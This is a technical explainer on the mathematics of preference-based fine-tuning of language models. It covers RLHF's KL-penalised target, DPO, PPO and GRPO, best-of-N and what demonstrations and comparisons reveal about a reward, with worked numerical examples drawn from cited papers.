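At β = 1 in the example, the log ratios of new to old probability are 0.119 for A, −0.881 for B and 2.119 for C. Each is 0.881 below the original reward, because ln Z = 0.881. The differences between them are the same as in the original reward, with C 2 above A and A 1 above B. The log ratio times β is the policy's *implicit reward*, and it contains everything that could be learned about the original reward from comparisons.

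This holds for any finite β. At β = 10 the policy is nearly identical to the reference model, but multiplying its small log ratios by 10 still puts C exactly 2 above A.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the inversion to skip the reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β ln Z cancels, leaving

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β ln( π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) − β ln( π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) ) ).

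A language model can compute every term on the right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) therefore trains the policy itself to predict the judges' choices, by minimising −ln of the probability that this formula gives to each recorded choice. This loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score.

When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, every implicit reward is zero, and the predicted chance that C beats A is 50%. A record of C beating A raises the probability of C and lowers that of A. The strength of this push is β times the predicted probability of the opposite outcome, so it weakens as the prediction improves. Once the predicted chance that C wins reaches 88%, each record of C winning pushes with strength 0.12β, and each record of A winning pushes in the opposite direction with strength 0.88β. If C wins 88% of the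 comparisons, the total pushes in the two directions cancel and training settles.

Comparisons of A with C don't determine the probability of B, however. They fix the ratio of C's probability to A's at about 1 to 4, and a policy that gives B half of the probability can match that ratio as well as π\* does. Similarly, Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, so the policy is free to move away from the reference model before it gets there. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same rewards and both are fitted perfectly, although the two methods often perform differently in experiments.

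### Reaching the target by trial and error

InstructGPT's method, PPO, belongs to a family called *policy gradients*. The policy writes an answer, which earns the penalised reward

r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The program subtracts a baseline, such as the average penalised reward, from the answer's penalised reward. It then raises the answer's probability if the result is positive and lowers it if the result is negative.

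In the example, the penalty starts at zero and the average reward is 0.66. A is therefore 0.34 above average, B is 0.66 below, and C is 2.34 above. But the policy produces C only 2% of the time, so C's expected push at the start is 0.02 × 2.34 = 0.05, against 0.20 for A. C has a 55% chance of not appearing at all in a batch of 30 answers. As C becomes more common, its penalty grows. At π\*, all three answers earn the same penalised reward of 0.881, so the expected push on each is zero.

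Not all implementations optimise this target. Some programs add a sampled estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiate it, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that several versions of this give the wrong gradient. The simplest estimate is the log ratio, whose gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so it applies no penalty. A popular lower-noise estimate penalises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π_ref‖π).

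Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the PPO variant that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the answers' average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division changes the balance between reward and penalty, although Dymetman treats GRPO as optimising the penalised objective above. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that when a policy concentrates on one answer, the standard deviation shrinks, which reduces the penalty's effective weight.

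### Best-of-N and cloning the best samples

*Best-of-N* doesn't require training the policy. The reference model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that each answer is selected. In the three-answer example, B is selected only if all N answers are B, which has probability 0.38ᴺ. C is selected unless every answer is A or B, so it has probability 1 − 0.98ᴺ. A has the remaining probability.

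With N = 9, best-of-N picks C 16.6% of the time, the same as in the β = 1 target, but it picks B only 0.02% of the time, compared with 15.8% in the target. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so it almost always picks A over B even though B's reward is just 1 point lower. For the same reason, raising C's reward from 3 to 300 would not change how often best-of-N picks each one.

Researchers often calculate how far best-of-N moves from the reference model with the formula

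KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula can be derived by ranking each answer by the share u of reference answers that score below it, assuming no ties. For reference answers, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of N, u has density N uᴺ⁻¹, and averaging ln(N uᴺ⁻¹) over that density gives the result.

Beirami and colleagues prove that when the model can produce the same answer twice, the formula gives an upper bound on the KL rather than its exact value. For N = 9 in the example, the formula gives 1.31, while the true KL is 0.62. In their example, a model gives two answers with equal probability. The true KL cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100 and keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely answer is well below 1. This is usually true of long answers, which a model rarely repeats word for word,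 but false for a yes-or-no question.

They also show that a best-of-N answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This is because the fresh answer is one of N + 1 draws from the same model, so it has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being the best. The limit is 90% with 9 samples and rises only to 99% with 99.

Best-of-N isn't exactly optimal for the penalised objective. In the example, best-of-9 has an average reward of 1.33, while the formula for π\* gives a policy with the same KL and an average of about 1.46. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under its assumptions, that as outputs get longer, best-of-N and the best policy within a matching KL limit converge. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N won more comparisons than reinforcement learning for the same KL. This is consistent with the theory, since a trained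 policy may fall well short of π\*. The main drawback of best-of-N is the number of samples it needs. Its KL is never more than ln N, so reaching a KL of 10 would take at least 22,000 samples for every prompt.

A developer can do the extra sampling once, in training, by cloning the winning answers into the model. Meta did this with Llama 2, fine-tuning it on best-of-N outputs. The loss is the SFT loss from the previous section, but the reference model generates the demonstrations and the reward model selects them. For tasks with a checker, developers can use a simpler version in which they sample many answers, discard the wrong ones and clone the rest. Dymetman calls the distribution of the remaining answers the *filtered model*. It is also the limit of π\* as β approaches zero when every correct answer has reward 1 and every wrong one has reward 0.

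### RLHF as imitation of an imagined demonstrator

We can also picture π\* as the result of filtering. A hypothetical writer samples drafts from the reference model and keeps each draft y with probability e^((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward any answer can get. The kept drafts follow π\* exactly, so RLHF trains a policy to imitate this writer. At β = 1 in the example, the writer keeps every C draft, 13.5% of the A drafts and 5% of the B drafts, which is about one draft in eight overall.

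Korbak and colleagues describe the same thing in Bayesian terms. The reference model is a prior belief about what to write, the reward is evidence, and π\* is the updated belief. This reading is literal when r(y) is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, because π\* is then the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the penalty sets the strength of the update. With a very weak penalty, the evidence counts as almost certain, and a stronger penalty makes the update more modest. With an infinite β, the imagined writer keeps every draft, which is plain imitation.

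Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation without the KL term makes text degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it also matches a target distribution. This is a good explanation of why the model's writing stays fluent. It is less convincing as an argument that reward maximisation doesn't matter, because the reward determines which target the policy matches, and a small β can make that target as narrow as pure reward maximisation would. Their argument is more useful for separating two ways RLHF can fail. The target may be wrong because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or the policy may fit a good target badly.

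They also admit that their account doesn't explain some experimental results. In training runs at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL from the starting model. The formula for π\* predicts this relationship near the reference model, where reward rises by about s × √(2 × KL), with s the standard deviation of the reference model's rewards. It doesn't explain why the relationship should stay linear further out, or why a policy partway through training should behave like the optimal policy for some larger β.

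### What the direction of the KL changes

SFT minimises KL(demonstrators‖π), and RLHF minimises KL(π‖π\*). The order of the arguments affects the result only when π cannot represent its target exactly. Otherwise, the divergence in either order reaches its minimum of zero when π equals the target.

Suppose the target answers a question "yes" 48% of the time, "no" 48% of the time and "it depends" 4% of the time. A crude policy tosses a coin twice and answers "yes" on two heads, "no" on two tails and "it depends" on one of each. Its only adjustable setting is the coin's bias.

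| | "Yes" | "It depends" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| Best fit by KL(target‖π), as in SFT | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Best fit by KL(π‖target), as in RLHF | 89% | 11% | 0.3% |

The SFT fit covers both common answers but puts half of its probability on an answer that is rare under the target. The RLHF fit concentrates on one common answer and gives the other almost no probability. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives an equally good fit. This is what people usually mean when they say that imitation spreads probability over everything the demonstrators do, while RLHF concentrates it.

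Lack of variety after RLHF can also come from the training target itself. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual intuition doesn't fully apply to penalised reinforcement learning, because the penalty also determines the target's shape. They find that the target tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak or all correct answers get equal rewards, whichever direction the penalty uses. Under the formula for π\*, two correct answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If one was 60 times as common as the other, it remains so even when the policy matches π\* exactly.

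Dymetman compares two policies on a toy problem with three correct answers and two wrong ones. The first is correct 93% of the time and gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the filtered model. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the penalised objective once the penalty weight β falls below about 0.064. So although π\* approaches the varied filtered model as β shrinks, a network that can't quite reach it may score higher by repeating a few safe answers. Dymetman suggests that this explains why models trained with checkable rewards solve more problems than the base model on the first attempt but can solve fewer when both get many attempts at each problem.

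### The missing demonstrations

The SFT loss averages over answers that a demonstrator wrote. RLHF has no such answers, because no real writer follows π\*. It can score any answer the policy produces, and these scores can be used to work out how much more likely one answer should be than another, but they can't be used to generate answers from π\*. This is a large part of why RLHF uses KL(π‖π\*), which requires samples only from the policy.

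The SFT direction would preserve more variety, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls sampling from the target intractable and instead approximates this direction within each group of sampled answers. The imagined writer is easy to simulate when there are only three answers, but for a language model nobody knows the highest possible reward, and the share of drafts worth keeping can be tiny. Even in the three-answer example, that share falls from 12% at β = 1 to 2% at β = 0.25.

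Another option is to keep every sample and weight it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that clones the policy's own answers, weighting each by how much more often the target would produce it than the policy does. At the start of training with β = 1, the relative weights are 2.7 for A, 1 for B and 20 for C. C makes up 2% of the samples but has 17% of the total weight, and a batch of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no C. At β = 0.25, the same 2% has 99% of the weight. The resulting updates are very noisy, but Korbak and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline, as in ordinary policy gradients, made training more stable, especially with small batches.

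The analogy with imitation is exact for best-of-N and filtered fine-tuning, where the model clones selected answers that already exist. Even then, a reward model selected them, and it may be wrong about answers unlike those the judges compared. A person or another model wrote every SFT demonstration in response to the prompt. In the example, the reference model writes answer C 2% of the time, and C's high score may be extrapolated from comparisons of quite different answers. If C actually deserved the same reward as B, the correct target at β = 1 would give it 1%, but the policy learns to write it 17% of the time.

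## What demonstrations and comparisons reveal about the reward

RLHF infers the reward from what people do, such as writing an answer or picking one. Any such inference assumes something about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

### One model for both kinds of data

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of event. In both, a person faces a set of options and picks option y with probability

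P(y) = e^(λ r(y)) / Σ e^(λ r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The coefficient λ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the person almost always picks the best. (Many papers write λ as β, which is also the letter for the penalty weight in RLHF.)

In a comparison, the options are the two answers on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the answers the person could have written. With λ = 1:

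- demonstration: P(y | x) = e^(r(x, y)) / Σ e^(r(x, y′)), summed over every possible answer
- comparison: P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^(r(x, y₁)) / (e^(r(x, y₁)) + e^(r(x, y₂)))

The second formula is the Bradley–Terry model in a different form. The three answers from the previous section have rewards of 1 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. A person who follows the choice model writes A 11.4% of the time, B 4.2% and C 84.4%. When comparing C with A, the same person prefers C 88% of the time. Both ln(84.4/11.4) and ln(88/12) are about 2, the true difference in reward between C and A.

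A constant added to every reward cancels in the demonstration formula, just as it does in comparisons. For a single prompt, then, unlimited data of either kind would determine only the gaps between rewards. The missing constant is harmless because it also cancels in the formula for the best policy π\*. However, the inferred size of the gaps depends on the assumed λ, since a gap of 2 with λ = 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 1 with λ = 2. Assuming the wrong λ therefore has the same effect on the policy as setting the wrong KL penalty.

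One demonstration usually rules out more reward functions than one comparison. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, their choice can show that the robot should avoid the rug, but not that it should reach the goal. A demonstrated path shows both, since the person could have steered the robot anywhere.

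That extra information depends on knowing what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a developer can get the options wrong when they are unstated. For example, a contractor who writes a plain answer about bread may never have thought of a better one, but the formula treats the better answer as one the contractor considered and mostly rejected.

### What unlimited data would determine

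Identifying a reward is more complicated when it is spread over many steps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) group together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. No amount of that data can distinguish between the members of a group. This ambiguity is harmless if every member also leads to the same result in the developer's intended use, such as finding the best policy.

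*Potential shaping* is one way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for final states, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, each Φ along the way is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes only by −Φ(start). Suppose the prompt is "The color of the sky", and the answer "is blue" should get a total reward of 1 and "is green" should get 0. One reward function gives 0 for "is", then 1 for "blue" or 0 for "green". Another gives 1 for "is", then 0 for "blue" or −1 for "green". The totals agree, so the two functions have the same best policy and can't be told apart by comparing complete answers.

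Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. They consider two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator applies the choice model at every step, using the best total reward still achievable after each action. A *maximum-entropy* demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The two can act differently when a task has several steps, but their demonstrations leave the same ambiguity about the reward.

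| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who takes all the best actions and no others | Almost everything except which actions are best |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrations | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its random outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | How reward is spread over the steps, and a constant added to every total |
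| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Nothing, for steps that can actually occur |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least as much as with noisy ones, and also the scale |

A noiseless judge always picks the option with the higher total, while a noisy judge follows the choice model. Noisy judges are more informative because how often they make mistakes depends on the size of the gap between the totals. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risk is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A noiseless judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11. A noisy judge with λ = 0.1 prefers winning to safety 75% of the time if the prize is 11, but 71%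 if it is 9.

Telling 75% from 71% takes several hundred comparisons of the same pair, and it works only if the judge's mistakes follow the assumed formula. Working out which steps produced the reward can also take a lot of data. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed dataset in which each run of H steps has one label for its total reward. They prove that the number of runs needed to get within a fixed distance of the best policy grows as H⁴, so doubling the length of the runs requires 16 times as many of them. One of those factors of H comes from having a single label per run instead of a label on every step. Their upper bound for comparisons of whole runs grows with H at the same rate.

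### When the ambiguity changes the best policy

If the environment stays the same and people behave as assumed, most of these types of data are enough to find a policy with the highest average reward. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which are not enough in gambles like the one above.

RLHF needs more than the order of the rewards because, with the KL penalty, π\* also depends on the sizes of the gaps between them. Perfect demonstrators and perfect judges therefore don't provide enough information to compute π\*, even for a single prompt. Best-of-N can still work with perfect judges, since it uses only the order.

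Comparisons can also fail to show whether a policy should finish quickly or slowly. Knox and colleagues describe a maze in which the reward is −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal forever. If judges compare only clips of equal length, the extra 2 per step cancels, so their choices can't rule out the changed reward. Similarly, if the two answers in every text comparison had the same number of tokens, a bonus per token would not affect the comparisons, but a policy trained with that bonus would write longer answers.

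A change in the environment is a bigger problem for rewards learned from demonstrations. Suppose a lever opens the left or right door with equal probability, and a person doesn't care whether anyone pulls it. The left door might be worth 10 and the right one −10, or the reverse. Pulling the lever is worth zero on average either way, so the person behaves the same in both cases. If a repair then makes the lever always open the left door, pulling it is worth 10 under one reward and −10 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change at all, a reward learned from such behaviour can assign that action any value in the new environment.

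Comparisons of completed runs would settle the question, because the judge sees which door opened. The problem can arise for an agent that acts on replies from users or other programs, since those replies vary, but not within a single written answer, where the chosen token always appears.

### Separating what people want from how they act

All of these results assume that people follow the choice model. Suppose a customer-service writer, out of habit, opens a reply with an apology (A) 70% of the time and with the solution (B) 30% of the time. With λ = 1, these demonstrations imply that A's reward is higher than B's by ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. But when shown both replies side by side, the same person picks B 80% of the time, which implies that B's reward is higher by ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39.

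An SFT model trained on this writer produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. RLHF at β = 1 would raise B to 63% with the reward inferred from the comparisons, but would raise A to 84% with the reward inferred from the demonstrations. Pooling the data doesn't help, because a hundred demonstrations and a hundred comparisons contain 110 choices of B and 90 of A. This implies a reward gap of 0.20 in favour of B, which matches neither how the person writes nor how they judge.

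It is tempting to trust the comparisons, since habit plainly distorted the writing. But judges have their own failings, such as a taste for answers that agree with them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. At least three explanations fit the writer's 70–30 split exactly:

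- The writer prefers A by 0.85 and follows the choice model with λ = 1.
- The writer prefers B by 0.85 but has λ = −1, and so tends to pick the worse option.
- The writer has no preference and writes A 70% of the time out of habit.

Watching the writer in more situations can't rule out the second explanation, because reversing both the reward and the planner always gives the same behaviour. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original, and the pure-habit explanation is among the simplest available because it does little more than describe what the writer does.

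Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a believable account of a human is much more complicated than this. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about people's desires or rationality that it can't get from observation. People must share some of these already, since they often agree about each other's motives.

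Choosing between two answers is also behaviour, so the argument applies equally to comparisons and demonstrations. A developer who trusts comparisons more assumes that people judge answers better than they write them. That assumption is often reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

Weaker assumptions about the demonstrator yield less information about the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning the task. If we assume only that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, the behaviour determines the preferred action in each state but not how the other actions compare. If we assume Boltzmann rationality, we can estimate the whole reward function, with accuracy that depends on how often the learner visits each state. But the paper points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would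 have to know the exact value of every action, and people still learning a task do not know this.

### What a judge takes into account

A developer also has to decide what judges are comparing. When Christiano and colleagues showed people short video clips, they assumed that people would favour the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge by *regret*, or how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

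regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)),

where V(s) is the most total reward that an agent can still earn from state s.

In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The first car starts somewhere safe (V = 0) and ends where a crash is unavoidable (V = −100), so its clip has a total reward of 0 and a regret of 100. The second starts where a scrape is the best possible outcome (V = −5) and ends safe (V = 0), so its clip has a total reward of −5 and a regret of 0. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, but the summed-reward model predicts they will prefer the first.

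To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known dollar rewards, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. Both probabilities are modest, although the game was designed so that people would struggle to work out the best route. Rewards learned under either model produced near-optimal policies with larger shares of the data, but the regret model did so more often with smaller shares.

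The two models make identical predictions for complete runs that begin in the same state, if actions have predictable results. Whole answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the distinction doesn't matter for ordinary RLHF on single answers. It could matter when judges rate one turn of a conversation or a few steps of an agent's work. For example, if an agent has spent ten steps reading documentation and achieved nothing yet, its rating depends on whether the judge considers where those steps lead.

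If people judge by regret but a developer fits the summed-reward model, the learned reward for each step is r + V(s′) − V(s). This is potential shaping with Φ = V and γ = 1, so the best policy in the original environment is unchanged. But the learned reward also depends on that environment and may be misleading in another.

### How wrong the model of the person can be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much error methods that learn from demonstrations can tolerate. A method that assumes perfect demonstrators tolerates none. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the best policy if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, but it ranks all policies correctly only if the sole error in its model of the person is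 the value of the Boltzmann parameter λ.

If the customer-service writer prefers B, even the more lenient condition fails, because the writer's most common choice is the worse one. Random mistakes make the gaps look smaller without changing their direction, but a strong habit can reverse them.

Small errors about the person's patience or the environment can be just as damaging. Suppose someone discounts with γ = 0.99 and the developer assumes 0.98. Potential shaping with γ = 0.99 doesn't affect the person's behaviour, so Φ could be any size given the data. But under γ = 0.98 the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each arrival in a state s′ adds (0.99 − 0.98) × Φ(s′), before discounting. If Φ is 1,000 for some state, each visit adds 10, which may be enough to make the policy return there repeatedly. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where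 two nearly unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that no error in γ is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for errors about how the environment responds to actions.

These are worst-case results. A learner biased towards small rewards is unlikely to choose a Φ of 1,000, but its accuracy would then come from that bias, not the data. Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny change in observed behaviour can produce a completely different reward. Their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent, such as a writer who chooses one answer 50.1% of the time, and they acknowledge that such cases may be rare. InstructGPT's training also avoids the problems with discounting and unpredictable environments, because it gives each answer one score and then ends the episode.

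### Comparisons from many judges, or from none

The choice model describes one person with one reward function. Preference datasets usually combine the judgements of many people, and developers sometimes produce comparisons with no judge at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a Bradley–Terry reward means in such cases. The model fits perfectly if the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate sources, and the reward of an answer is then

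r(y) = ln( probability that the winners' source writes y / probability that the losers' source writes y ).

A developer can create comparison data by labelling a strong model's answers as winners and a weak model's as losers. The reward learned from this data measures how much more often the strong model gives an answer than the weak one does. If the strong model gives a stock answer four times as often, that answer's reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, whether or not people like it.

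When no reward function fits the comparisons, training finds the one whose predictions are closest to the judges' choices in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs they compared. The result therefore depends on how often the developer has judges compare each pair. Suppose a third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. If they compare all pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. If they compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first and C second. It predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, but judges prefer C to A 67% of the time.

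*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning implicitly combines the preferences of judges who disagree by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. This can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it averages 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward.

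This gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and A comes first. As a partial remedy, the paper estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A would have a wide range because people either love it or hate it, while B's would be narrower. When applied to chatbots, this method revealed disagreements hidden in the data and made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around their safety training.

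However, pairwise choices may not contain enough information to reconstruct the disagreement. Suppose half of the judges rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is then a 50–50 split, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first case and A in the second, but the anonymous pairwise choices are the same in both cases. Raheja and Pochhi report a more general result that identifying a mixture of preferences requires rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's labelers produced such rankings, but the team split them into pairs to train a single reward model.

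## Recovering a reward from demonstrations alone

InstructGPT's reward came entirely from comparisons, and its demonstrations trained only the SFT model. Several papers argue that SFT also learns a reward, and that developers can extract it from the finished model and train on it without any judge. The argument comes from *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that, combined with a bonus for varied behaviour, would make a policy act like the demonstrators.

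### A game between a reward and a policy

The search can be set up as a game. One player chooses a reward r(y) for every answer, the other chooses a policy π, and the payoff is

L(π, r) = (demonstrators' average reward) − (policy's average reward) − H(π) − ψ(r).

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −ln π(y), which is larger when answers are more varied. ψ(r) is an optional penalty, for example on large rewards. The reward player maximizes L, so it gives high rewards to answers that the demonstrators write more often than the policy does. The policy player minimizes L, so it moves toward those answers while staying as varied as it can.

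For a fixed reward, the policy player is solving the penalised objective from RLHF with β = 1 and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Its best response is π_r(y) = e^(r(y)) / Z, and its average reward plus entropy is then ln Z. If ψ is zero and p is the demonstrators' distribution,

L = Σ p(y) r(y) − ln Z = Σ p(y) ln π_r(y).

The right-hand side is the average log-probability of the demonstrations, which is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. Finding the best reward is therefore the same problem as SFT. Suppose again that demonstrators answer "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, and fix the reward for "no" at zero:

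| Reward for "yes" | Policy's "yes" rate | Demonstrators' average reward | ln Z | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.59 | 1.20 | −0.61 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 1.54 | 2.30 | −0.76 |

A reward of 2.20 gives the demonstrators more, but gives the policy's response even more. The payoff is highest at 0.85, where the policy matches the demonstrators.

Choosing rewards by likelihood is older than language models. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) compared this approach with other inverse reinforcement learning methods and found that it did best on every problem studied.

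### The same result token by token

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for rewards on single tokens. It shows that SFT is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), an earlier imitation method that solves the policy player's problem in advance and searches only over the other player's choices.

Let V(s) be the highest total of future reward plus entropy that a policy can achieve from state s, with V = 0 once the answer is complete. The best policy then satisfies

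ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the text with token a appended. Adding this up over an answer cancels every V except the one at the prompt, so the log-probability of the answer is its total reward minus V(prompt). Averaged over the demonstrations, this is the payoff L again, because V(prompt) is the same quantity as ln Z. The cancellation works because appending a token always leads to the same next state and because the sum doesn't discount later tokens.

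The equation allows V to take any value at the states between the prompt and the end of the answer. Changing V at those states is the potential shaping described in the previous section, so the demonstrations can't determine which tokens earned the reward.

### What the linear conjugate assumes

*Beyond Imitation* describes SFT as IQ-Learn with a "linear conjugate". In the general game, a function called the convex conjugate transforms the demonstrators' rewards before they enter the payoff. Its shape depends on how the designer measures the mismatch between the policy and the demonstrators. A linear conjugate leaves every reward unchanged, while the conjugate for the χ² divergence turns a reward of r into r − r²/4. This discourages extreme rewards, since a reward of 1 contributes 0.75, a reward of 2 contributes 1, and a reward of 4 contributes nothing.

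*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the χ² version to train language models. The loss is the SFT loss plus a weight λ times the square of the implied token reward, ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′). Setting λ to zero gives plain SFT.

Without a limit on rewards, the reward player can make the penalty for any mismatch arbitrarily large, so the policy has to match the data exactly. This matters when data are scarce. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely answers, only one of which appears in the demonstrations. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2, and β = 1, the demonstrated answer gets 79% and the others keep about 11% each. The paper presents this as an advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over SFT, but the difference comes entirely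 from the limit on the reward, and raising that limit moves the policy back toward the SFT result.

*Beyond Imitation* also proves that the error in the recovered reward is at most the policy's error divided by μ, where μ measures how strongly the penalty ψ curves. This bound can't be applied to SFT, where ψ and therefore μ are zero. The proof also assumes that the policy matches the demonstrators exactly at the solution, which a curved penalty generally prevents because it limits the rewards.

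### SFT and DPO in one space

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar game but replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Each policy then has a corresponding implicit reward, as in DPO. The paper describes SFT and DPO as two ways of moving through the space of these policy-reward pairs. SFT raises the implicit reward of demonstrated answers, and DPO raises that of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

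They derive SFT by measuring mismatch with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. But the conjugate of total variation is linear only for rewards between −½ and ½, and the derivation drops this limit. Without it, the derivation reduces to the exact-match requirement described above.

In the loss they derive, the base model's log-probability appears only as a constant. Its gradient is zero, so nothing in SFT holds the model near its starting point. Wang and colleagues propose compensating with smaller steps. They cut the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B and to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B, then ran DPO with its usual settings. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed reference model, and corrected the win rates for length:

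| Model | Stage | Usual SFT rate | Lower SFT rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | After SFT | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Mistral-7B | After DPO | 15.6% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | After SFT | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | After DPO | 17.3% | 19.4% |

Most of the benefit appeared only after DPO, and it didn't extend to every method and benchmark. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, in place of DPO, Mistral's win rate on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. The models trained at the usual rate were also checkpoints that another team had released, so other differences in training may have contributed.

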